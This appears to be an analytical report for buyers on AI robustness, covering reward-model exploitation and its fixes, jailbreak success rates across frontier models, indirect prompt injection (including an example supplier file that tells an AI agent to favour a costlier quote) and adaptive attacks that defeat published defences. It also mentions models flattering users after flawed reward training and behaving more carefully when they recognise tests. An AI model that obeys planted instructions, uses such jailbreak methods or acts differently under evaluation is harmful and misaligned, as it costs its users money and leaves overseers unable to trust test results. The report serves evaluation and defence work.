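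$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha\,(w \cdot v)\,v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, moving an answer along $v$ no longer changes its score. The full method removes several such directions together, one for each type of flaw. According to the paper's summary, it raised the share of correct choices by an average of 21.1 percentage points for the targeted types of flaw, though the detailed results imply about 24 points. According to the text, scores on other types of flaw also rose for all eight models, but the detailed results show small declines for three.

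The edit takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it requires examples of each flaw and access to the reward model's internals. Liu and colleagues didn't use the edited models for RLHF, so nobody knows whether a policy would learn to exploit other errors instead.

Ono and colleagues leave the reward model alone and change how the policy learns from it. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the weights $w$ would have to change before an answer moved from above its group's average score to below it, or the reverse. For answer $j$, this margin is

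$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

where $A_j$ is the answer's score minus the group's average, and $\bar h$ is the group's average list of numbers. Training then multiplies the answer's influence by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. With $\epsilon = 1$, an answer with a margin of 10 keeps 90% of its influence, one with a margin of 1 has none, and one with a margin of 0.5 has its effect reversed. Fragile verdicts therefore matter less, and the most fragile count the other way.

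The method adds almost no computing time. It helped most where the reward model was weakest, as the last rows of this table show:

| Repair | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Tamber and colleagues) | Successful attacks: simple edits | 93% | 63% |
| The same | Successful attacks: natural word swaps | 99% | 97% |
| HARVE (Liu and colleagues) | Sound answer preferred, for targeted flaws (mean of detailed results) | 62% | 86% |
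| SignCert-PO (Ono and colleagues) | Summaries that beat a human-written one, 1-billion-parameter model | 21% | 60% |
| The same | The same, 3-billion-parameter model | 90% | 91% |

In one of the six settings that Ono and colleagues tested, their method did slightly worse than standard training. They also tuned each method using the gold model, an advantage over real developers, who would have to use human judgements. With $\beta = 0.001$, their method collapsed too, so it can supplement the divergence penalty but not replace it.

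Averaging several reward models is an older idea with mixed results. In Ono and colleagues' tests, one such method did worse than ordinary training on the smallest model, and earlier work they cite found that a group of reward models still fails when they all make the same mistake. These fixes all make errors rarer or harder to find, but none makes a reward model safe to optimise without limit.

### What a buyer would see

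A company that buys a model trained with human feedback is less likely to get gibberish than answers that are needlessly long, sound certain and agree with what the user seems to believe. Earlier studies cited by Zhang and colleagues found that reward models overvalue long answers and can prefer answers that look correct to people over answers that are correct. The flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 was an unusually visible case of a badly chosen reward.

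These faults are hard to catch because they also make answers more appealing at first, so satisfaction ratings can rise while accuracy falls. A compliance officer may find an answer clearer without its caveats, and a customer may be happier with a support assistant that wrongly agrees that the company owes a refund.

Scores from a judge model may not help, because the judge may have the same preferences as the reward model that shaped the answers. A buyer would learn more by testing the model on questions from the buyer's own business that have known answers, including some in which the user is confidently wrong. In a comparison of two models, matching the answers for length, as the legal part of RewardHackBench does, helps keep the longer answer from winning merely because it looks more thorough.

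## How well do finished models resist hostile prompts?

The best-defended commercial models now resist nearly all ready-made jailbreaks that seek help with weapons or hacking, but attacks that cost less than $300 to find work on some competitors' flagship models. An attacker who adjusts each prompt to the model's replies can still get harmful answers from the best-defended models on several per cent of requests, and on far more in some subjects.

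Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, shows that resistance to hostile prompts now depends heavily on safeguards around the model. It shares one underlying model with Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so anyone may use it, while organisations working in those fields must apply for Mythos. Outside testers have published detailed results for the two previous versions of Fable and for several rivals from mid-2026.

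### Five weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit

Persuasion and role-play exploit a model's tendency to go along with a plausible story about who is asking and why. Unfamiliar encodings put a request into a form that the model can read but that its safety training rarely covered. Long conversations let an attacker approach a forbidden subject in small steps that each look like a natural continuation of the last. Automated search tries many variations of a prompt and keeps those that come closest to working. Altered images carry the request, or a change designed to mislead the model, in a form that text filters may not check.

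Automated search for hostile prompts became widely known in 2023, when researchers found that text optimised on open models could also bypass the safeguards of closed commercial ones. The text looked like gibberish, and a single string worked for many different requests. In newer methods, a language model writes readable prompts and revises them after each refusal.

Attackers usually combine several techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can form more than 100 million attacks, so a developer can't defend a model by blocking known prompts one at a time.

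### From ten minutes to seven hours

In 2024, British government testers found that basic attacks on leading models succeeded in 90 to 100% of cases. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reports more mixed results. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak, in this case one that works across a range of harmful requests about biological misuse.

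The expert broke the first system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method. The two jailbreaks nevertheless worked about equally well. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and the answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

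The 40-fold figure comes from only two systems and from one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the institute's work, puts the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

Buyers can't assume that a more capable model is harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). According to the UK AI Security Institute, resistance depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into building and testing defences.

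### What does a reusable jailbreak cost?

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, compared four flagship models using 360 harmful requests. The requests were divided equally among five subjects (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats). They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

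The researchers drew 1,000 combinations of building blocks at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500. They used small trials to eliminate most of the attacks that failed, then ran the full set of requests only with the rest.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
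| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Both kinds of attack did best in the same subjects, so the expert mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every subject tested, but the technical report doesn't support this. The $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one subject. None of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 was universal for biology, compared with ten on the previous version, Grok 4.3. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, so it improved only in biology.

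Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still have universal jailbreaks, despite the zeros in the table. If 0.3% of the 100 million combinations worked, there would be 300,000 working attacks, but a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. This is why FAR.AI gives a minimum cost instead of declaring the models secure. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, because running them on this scale would have cost too much. They expect such attacks to work better against the strongest models.

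Other testers find similar differences between providers. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security vendor, gave Claude Sonnet 5 a security score of 93 and Grok 4.3 a score of 16, although leading models were becoming more similar in capability.

### Attackers who learn from refusals

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models against adaptive attacks. An uncensored open-weight model ran the attacks without human help, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from malware and fraud to insults and unsafe medical advice. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

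In the tree-search attack, the attacker develops several versions of a prompt at once and drops the least promising. In repeated rewriting, the attacker revises a prompt after each refusal. In persuasion, the attacker rewords the request once, without feedback. The fixed disguises include encodings and standard templates.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
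| Repeated rewriting (not all subjects covered) | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

Fixed disguises rarely worked, with 80 successes in about 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. FAR.AI likewise found no universal jailbreak for either model. The adaptive results look worse partly because Franco covered a much wider range of subjects and counted any single harmful answer to a prompt tailored to that request. FAR.AI counted only attacks that an attacker could reuse on most requests in a dangerous subject.

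Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the least resistant overall, mainly because persuasion worked much better on it. The comparison isn't quite fair because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, and Franco is more certain of the direction of the change than of its size. Anthropic also found some decline in its own tests. Mythos 5.1, the version of the same model for approved users, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In conversations with many turns, it did about as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

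Some of Fable 5's advantage came from returning empty replies. It answered only 56% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the attempts that got an answer, tree search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%), and slightly more often against Fable 5.1 (12.1%). Persuasion success rates still differed widely, at 3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. An empty reply stops an attacker, but a company that chooses a model for its low attack success rate should check that the model still answers honest customers.

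Fixed attacks can also hide large differences between providers. *aiXamine* (2026) scored somewhat older models out of 100, with higher scores for stronger resistance:

| Model | Against one set of fixed jailbreaks | Against repeated rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 99.5 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20 |

A buyer who saw only the first column would think that the four models were almost equally safe.

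### Models that anyone can download

A developer that runs its own model can screen prompts and replies and fix weaknesses as testers find them. It has no such control over copies of an open-weight model that other people run.

In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but three simple attacks succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every subject. The quickest took about 15 minutes because the testers reused, without changes, a jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model that somebody had shared on social media. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes to develop.

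The testers used DeepSeek's own online service, where DeepSeek could have screened these prompts but evidently didn't do so effectively. It can still add screening there, but it can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Open-weight models can resist hostile prompts well. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, scored 99 against repeatedly rewritten prompts in the *aiXamine* tests, higher than Claude-4.5. But according to the UK AI Security Institute, people who hold the weights can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any separate monitor. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep customers away from the weights, but it has to add its own safeguards around the model.

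### What the success rates hide

A model's resistance to attack can vary widely by subject, which an overall success rate does not show. Franco found that tree search and persuasion attacks together succeeded against Fable 5 on only 0.3% of cybersecurity requests but 21.7% of requests for misinformation. Fable 5.1 also resisted nearly all cybersecurity attacks, but attacks succeeded on 45.6% of requests involving psychological manipulation and 31.7% of those involving white-collar crime. Opus 4.8 had different weak points, including phishing and ransomware, where the success rate was 26.7%.

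Developers have good reason to concentrate their safeguards on the few most dangerous subjects, some of which are also easier to protect. The UK institute points out that blocking a subject with few legitimate uses affects few honest users. Some monitors are designed to detect only one kind of misuse, so they don't protect against others.

The results also measure the model together with the safeguards the provider was using at the time. Testers who see only the final reply often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the exchange. For example, some of Fable 5's empty replies may have come from its filters. A provider can change these filters without renaming the model.

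Shortly after Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). On June 12, the US government restricted the model over a cybersecurity jailbreak (AI Safety Newsletter, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*). Anthropic made it available worldwide again on July 1 with a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Tests from before and after the change would therefore measure different levels of protection under the same product name. For nearly three weeks, companies also couldn't count on having access to the model.

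When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it also published an early draft of a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Simple counts of jailbreaks don't distinguish minor lapses from dangerous ones.

Then there are the judges. Testers can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, so they let language models decide which are harmful. FAR.AI's researchers labelled 600 replies by hand to check their own automated judge. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If these error rates held everywhere, a true success rate $p$ would appear as

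$$0.764\,p + 0.023\,(1-p)$$

A true rate of 1% would appear as about 3%, and a true rate of 50% as about 39%, so the gap between strong and weak models would look smaller than it is. Some universal jailbreaks could also go undetected, because one that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on 69%, below FAR.AI's 75% threshold. These figures are only a rough guide, since the judge's real error rates differ between subjects and models.

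The measured success rate also depends on how many judges must agree. For tree search and persuasion together, the rate against Opus 4.8 is 10.4% if one of Franco's five judges is enough, 5.8% if four must agree and 1.4% if all five must. Opus 4.8 is the least resistant of the three models under the most lenient rule, and Fable 5.1 is the least resistant under the stricter ones. Fable 5 is the most resistant under all of them. The June version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority of three judges and put the success rate of the strongest attack on Opus 4.8 at between 11% and 12%. The current figure is 8.5%.

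Franco's rates are probably still too low, because the five judges saw only replies that a first automated check had flagged. A judge also has to read the whole reply. In a small manual check of replies that all five judges had called harmful, all to Fable 5.1's persuasion prompts, about a fifth began with a refusal or warning and then supplied the harmful content.

### When the worry is a refund, not a weapon

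A retailer or bank may worry that a customer will talk its chatbot into breaking the refund policy, misquoting a contract, insulting somebody or revealing its hidden instructions. It usually has little reason to fear that the chatbot will help someone build a weapon, and a chatbot's resistance to requests about weapons is a poor predictor of these other risks.

A filter can flag almost any detailed request about nerve agents, but it can't do the same with refund requests, because most of them are legitimate. Whether a model is wrong to make a particular promise to a customer depends on the company's own rules, which the model's developer doesn't know. To protect the company, the model has to keep following the company's instructions when a customer pushes against them, which is a different skill from refusing harmful requests.

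Some of Franco's categories are closer to ordinary business problems. Against Fable 5.1, the combined success rate was 27.4% for insulting or harassing speech, which could embarrass a company. It was 9.5% for a broad category that includes legal, financial and medical advice, and 5.1% for intellectual property, which includes leaks of proprietary data. But Franco tested the models without a company's instructions or the other protections of a finished product, so these figures can't show how often a particular chatbot would fail.

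A small test by Ubicloud, a cloud company, suggests that a model can be much better at resisting jailbreaks than at protecting data. Opus 4.8 scored 100 on established jailbreak tests but 80.5 on data protection. Three other models scored between 93.5 and 100 on jailbreaks and between 62.2 and 75.2 on data protection. The data tests included Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks from an online game in which players try to get past the instructions guarding each other's accounts. They also included only 25 prompts about personal data, so small differences between the models are weak evidence that one protects data better than another. Opus 4.8's perfect jailbreak score doesn't show that it resists jailbreaks reliably either, since Franco's larger campaign got more than 1,300 harmful answers from it.

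These studies offer very little evidence about the most ordinary failures. Neither FAR.AI nor Franco measured how often a persistent customer can get an unauthorised discount, a false statement of contract terms or a copy of the chatbot's instructions. Franco's results on persuasion should still concern businesses, because persuasion needs no technical skill and a customer with a good story may not think of it as an attack. A model that training has made too agreeable could be especially easy to persuade.

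A company can test for these failures itself by listing the promises and disclosures its assistant must never make, then having people and an attacker model try to elicit them over several turns. These outcomes are often easier to judge than harmfulness, because a program can check whether a refund exceeded the limit or a reply contained a passage from the hidden instructions. Misquoted contract terms are harder to check, so someone who knows the contract may need to read the replies.

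The company should repeat these tests whenever the supplier changes the model, even for a minor update such as Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Cisco (2026) recommends publishing success rates for each type of attack with every new model, and holding back deployment if resistance to the most effective attacks gets worse.

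## What happens when hostile instructions arrive in documents and tool results?

An agent can obey hostile instructions that it finds in a file, an email or a web page, even if its user never sees them. In one widely used test, the best models now obey them in fewer than 1% of attempts. Other models do so far more often, and the risk grows when an agent operates a whole computer screen or an attacker can try repeatedly.

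### How a supplier's file can redirect a purchase

Suppose a manufacturer has an agent that buys parts. An employee asks it to compare quotes from three suppliers and draft an order for 10,000 valves from the cheapest. The quotes are $4.10, $4.25 and $4.60 per valve. The most expensive supplier's file contains, near the end, an instruction for any AI assistant that reads it to treat this supplier as the approved choice. If the agent obeys, the order costs $5,000 more than it should, and the employee may sign it because the agent's summary looks normal.

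When the agent asks to open a file, a program adds the file's text to what the model has already received, including the developer's standing instructions and the employee's request. The model then writes its next output, which may be a sentence for the employee or a call to another tool. The supplier's line is part of the text that shapes this output, just as the employee's request is.

Google DeepMind's paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* explains that the risk arises because the model's tools can reach a user's data and some of them also bring in material from people the user has no reason to trust. An attacker who succeeds can act with the user's permissions. For example, a supplier who can't log in to a manufacturer's purchasing system could use it through an agent that can.

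The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, according to VentureBeat. Developers now often call the attack indirect prompt injection when the hostile instructions arrive in a document or tool result, to distinguish it from direct injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions.

### Why the model can't simply ignore the file

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Today's language models have no such separation, because instructions and data reach them as one sequence of tokens. Chat systems insert markers that show where the user's turn or a tool result begins, but the model learns what those markers mean only from training, and nothing in its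 design forces it to follow them.

The agent would be useless if it ignored the file altogether, since its answer depends on the prices in it. Some instructions in documents are legitimate. A supplier may ask buyers to quote a reference number on the order, and an employee may tell the agent to follow the steps in a manual. The agent has to work out which instructions the employee would want it to follow.

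Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much here, because the supplier's line isn't harmful in itself. If the employee had asked the agent to treat that supplier as approved, the agent would have been right to obey. The model therefore has to judge who wrote an instruction and what authority that person has.

Standard preference training does little to teach a model to ignore hostile instructions in documents and tool results. The prompts that labellers saw when they compared answers usually came from people entitled to give instructions, so the better answer was usually the one that did what the prompt asked. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to favour obedience. If the pairs include no hostile documents, the reward model may score obeying a hostile line in a supplier's document about as high as ignoring it, or even higher. The RLHF objective then does not train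 the policy to ignore the line.

### Teaching models whose instructions count

Since 2024, some AI developers have trained models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's and both above anything in a tool result. The training examples contain conflicts between these sources, and the model earns a reward for following the higher-ranked one.

OpenAI reports that a model trained this way was better at resisting malicious instructions in tool results, and at handling unsafe requests when the developer had supplied safety rules. It didn't become less helpful, which matters because a model could also resist injections by refusing to do much with documents.

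Google DeepMind (2025) took a similar approach with Gemini. It used an automated attacker to write injections aimed at sensitive information, and fine-tuned the model to ignore them and carry out the user's original request. This lowered the attack success rate without significantly reducing performance on normal tasks. SecurityWeek reports that in one email scenario, an adaptive tree-search attack, like the one Franco used against Claude, succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

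OpenAI's more recent attacker, GPT-Red, is a model trained through self-play to find injections, and OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In an August 2026 update, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Because the two sets contain different attacks, the 75-fold difference doesn't reliably measure how much harder it is to resist attacks in documents than attacks from users. It does suggest that the training nearly eliminated failures on the direct attacks OpenAI knew about but left a real problem with the indirect ones.

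OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next flagship model resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of the direct ones. Failures on indirect attacks fell about 18-fold in one generation. But OpenAI used the same family of attackers in training, so these attacks are much like the opponents that the retrained Go programs had already faced. A test by outsiders gives better evidence of whether the resistance carries over to other attacks.

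### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking and testing AI systems, runs the best-known outside tests. One uses attacks from its indirect prompt injection arenas, where people compete to hijack agents. The version in OpenAI's card has 1,810 selected attacks from the first months of 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. An attack succeeds if text in untrusted content leads the agent to do something harmful, such as stealing or deleting data, compromising a system or making an unauthorised payment.

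The main figure is the estimated probability that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts, averaged over the harmful actions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's comparison from July. The two rows marked OpenAI come from the GPT-6 Astra card.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
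| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (best non-Claude model in July) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | – | 27.0% |

An attacker with one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol did better than an attacker with 15 attempts against Opus 5. Anthropic treats the injection results for Mythos 5 as also applying to Fable 5.

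More attempts help the attacker, but less than they would if attempts were independent. With an independent 3.1% chance per attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, almost twice the measured 20.0%. The successes are probably concentrated in scenarios where the model is weak.

GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI had trained it on GPT-Red's attacks. That training may have taught it to resist GPT-Red more than to resist people. OpenAI then extended the same approach for GPT-6 Astra, and the outside score improved from 27.0% to 8.5%. Training against an automated attacker can evidently carry over to attacks written by others, but the system card reports only finished models, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from this training.

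Anthropic published a score of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI published 27.0%, on what appears to be the same benchmark. They may have used different sets of attacks, model settings or safeguards. OpenAI also tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. Astra's 8.5% therefore can't be ranked precisely against Claude's scores, although it is clearly lower than Sol's score in the same comparison.

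The same models can rank in the opposite order on two different tests. On OpenAI's own indirect attacks, Sol had the highest failure rate of the three GPT-5.6 models at 3.77%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Luna at 2.94%. On Gray Swan's attacks, Sol did best and Luna did worst by a wide margin. A buyer who saw only OpenAI's figures might have chosen Luna for its security.

Agent Red Teaming, an older benchmark that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, covers 19 scenarios and allows up to 100 attempts. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, lists attack success rates of 0.6% for one attempt and 4.8% within 100 in a chart caption, although its text gives the first figure as 0.1%. For some Gemini models, the rate within 100 attempts reached 75.6%. In an earlier Gray Swan test, Anthropic reported rates of 4.7%, 33.6%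 and 63.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

The tests use different attacks and different numbers of attempts, so putting all these results on one graph would overstate how precisely anyone can measure the improvement. The 33.6% for Opus 4.5 within 10 attempts and the 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 are far enough apart to suggest real progress, but they don't show that Opus 5 is 17 times safer.

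### The same model in a different setting

In Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the success of attacks depended heavily on the agent's task. In a constrained coding task, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards, VentureBeat reports. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

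Several differences between the settings could explain this. A coding agent may have only a few permitted actions, whereas an agent that controls a screen can click on anything a person could. It also has to interpret everything on the screen as an image, including text unrelated to its task. The published figures don't show how much each of these contributes.

Browser agents fall between these settings. With thinking on and no safeguards, attackers succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat. The rate for Mythos Preview was 5.9%. Safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%, and turning thinking off as well cut it to zero in all 129 test environments.

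Most of the protection for Opus 4.8 in the browser therefore came from the safeguards around the model. A company that builds its own agent on such a model should find out whether it gets the same safeguards, because without them its rate may be closer to 31.5%. The rate was also lower with thinking off, so more reasoning doesn't automatically make an agent safer, though the difference between 0.5% and zero is small.

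| Model and task | How the rate is counted | No safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, constrained coding | Within 200 attempts | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical computer use | First attempt | 17.8% | – |
| The same | Within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6, browser | Per attempt | 50.7% | – |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Mythos Preview, browser | Per attempt | 5.9% | – |

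Even results for the same kind of task can be hard to compare. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that summarised Anthropic's June system card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents had success rates of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for the older Opus 4.6 was zero. Opus 4.8 may be slightly easier to attack, but it is at least as likely that the attacks had become stronger or the coding tasks harder.

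The GPT-6 Astra card describes an experiment in a setting that ordinary injection tests might overlook. OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task with no internet connection but with access to a simulated message board. Messages already on the board encouraged the agent to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information or approving illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them.

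OpenAI had revised this test repeatedly to bring out the behaviour, so the 52% doesn't estimate how often Sol would be misled in ordinary work. Still, Sol resisted about 96% of the indirect attacks in OpenAI's standard test, so its resistance depended heavily on the form in which the hostile instructions arrived.

### What can a fixed set of tests show?

Testing two versions of a model against the same fixed set of attacks can reveal an unintended decline in robustness. VentureBeat reports that on one OpenAI test of known attacks through connected services, GPT-5.4-thinking scored 0.998 for robustness and its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 0.963. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

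Such tests become less informative as developers train against them. OpenAI has since retired that one because recent models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. A high score on an old test may mean only that the model has learned to recognise old attacks. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* argues that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. Google's framework optimises each injection against the model, then tests it on many conversations that the attacker hasn't seen. The injection has to extract whatever sensitive information each conversation contains, which is harder than making a model produce a rude reply.

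The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 had an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. As with FAR.AI's zeros for jailbreaks, the true rate could still be above zero, here up to about 2.3% per scenario. That limit assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, and attackers have an incentive to make them different.

Real deployments can be safer or riskier than the tests suggest. Most invoices contain no hostile instructions, and TechRepublic rightly warns that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach. But an attacker who targets one company can learn which tools its agent has and what its documents look like. The purchasing agent's most likely failure, choosing the wrong supplier, is also much less dramatic than the data theft and system compromise that Gray Swan tests for. A model might refuse an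 order to send out passwords and still give some weight to a plausible note about an approved supplier.

Models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. If a model is more careful during tests than at work, its injection scores will overstate how well it resists attacks at work.

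Too much suspicion also causes problems. The journalist 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that OpenAI found its models sometimes mistook obstacles in its alignment tests for prompt injections. Some of those tests measure whether an agent respects a real warning, such as a notice that it lacks access to a file. An agent that dismisses real warnings as attacks is also unreliable, so a company should test for this as well as for resistance to injection.

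### Rapid progress or an unsolvable problem?

Results for the best models support the optimistic view. Anthropic's Boris Cherny wrote that "Opus 5 is our least prompt injectable model yet", in a comment quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026). In a matter of months, the attack success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark fell by nearly two thirds between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and by more than two thirds between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

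OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Schneier on Security calls preventing it "impossible in the general case", but agrees that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. The argument is that training makes a model confuse instructions and data less often, but doesn't separate the two in the way that protects a database.

"Impossible" may be too strong. One reader replied to Schneier that the paper cited for the claim is about jailbreaks, not injections, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. That is a reasonable objection to a claim about all possible systems, but it doesn't help a company whose agent runs on a current model, because nobody has shown that any current model is immune to injections.

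The two views are therefore compatible and differ mostly on how low a failure rate has to be. A rate of 0.2% per attempt may be acceptable if a successful attack produces a bad draft that a person will check, but it is harder to accept if the agent can make payments and anyone can send it a thousand emails.

Cheaper models also don't automatically improve when the best models do. In OpenAI's October figures, as 鲍 reports them, GPT-6 Sol, which paying ChatGPT users get, resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, and GPT-6 Luna, the free version, resisted 95.80%. Luna failed about 20 times as often as Astra. It also failed more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, had in August (4.2% against 2.9%), although OpenAI may have changed the attacks in between.

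## Which defences hold against an attacker who adapts?

Most published defences fail once an attacker can study them and adjust. Screening classifiers have held up fairly well on a few very dangerous subjects, and a new kind of training has sharply reduced prompt injection in one open model. System designs that restrict an agent's actions can limit the damage even when an attack succeeds, but they often make the agent less useful.

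### Twelve defences that looked strong

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers point out that developers usually measured those rates with a fixed set of old attacks, or with automated attacks not adapted to the defence. They instead used adaptive attacks, some automated and others devised by more than 500 people in an online competition.

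| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| The same | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| The same | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| The same | PIGuard | 71% |
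| Checks that rely on a secret | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
| The same | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Against fixed attacks, the success rate was as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% for Meta-SecAlign.

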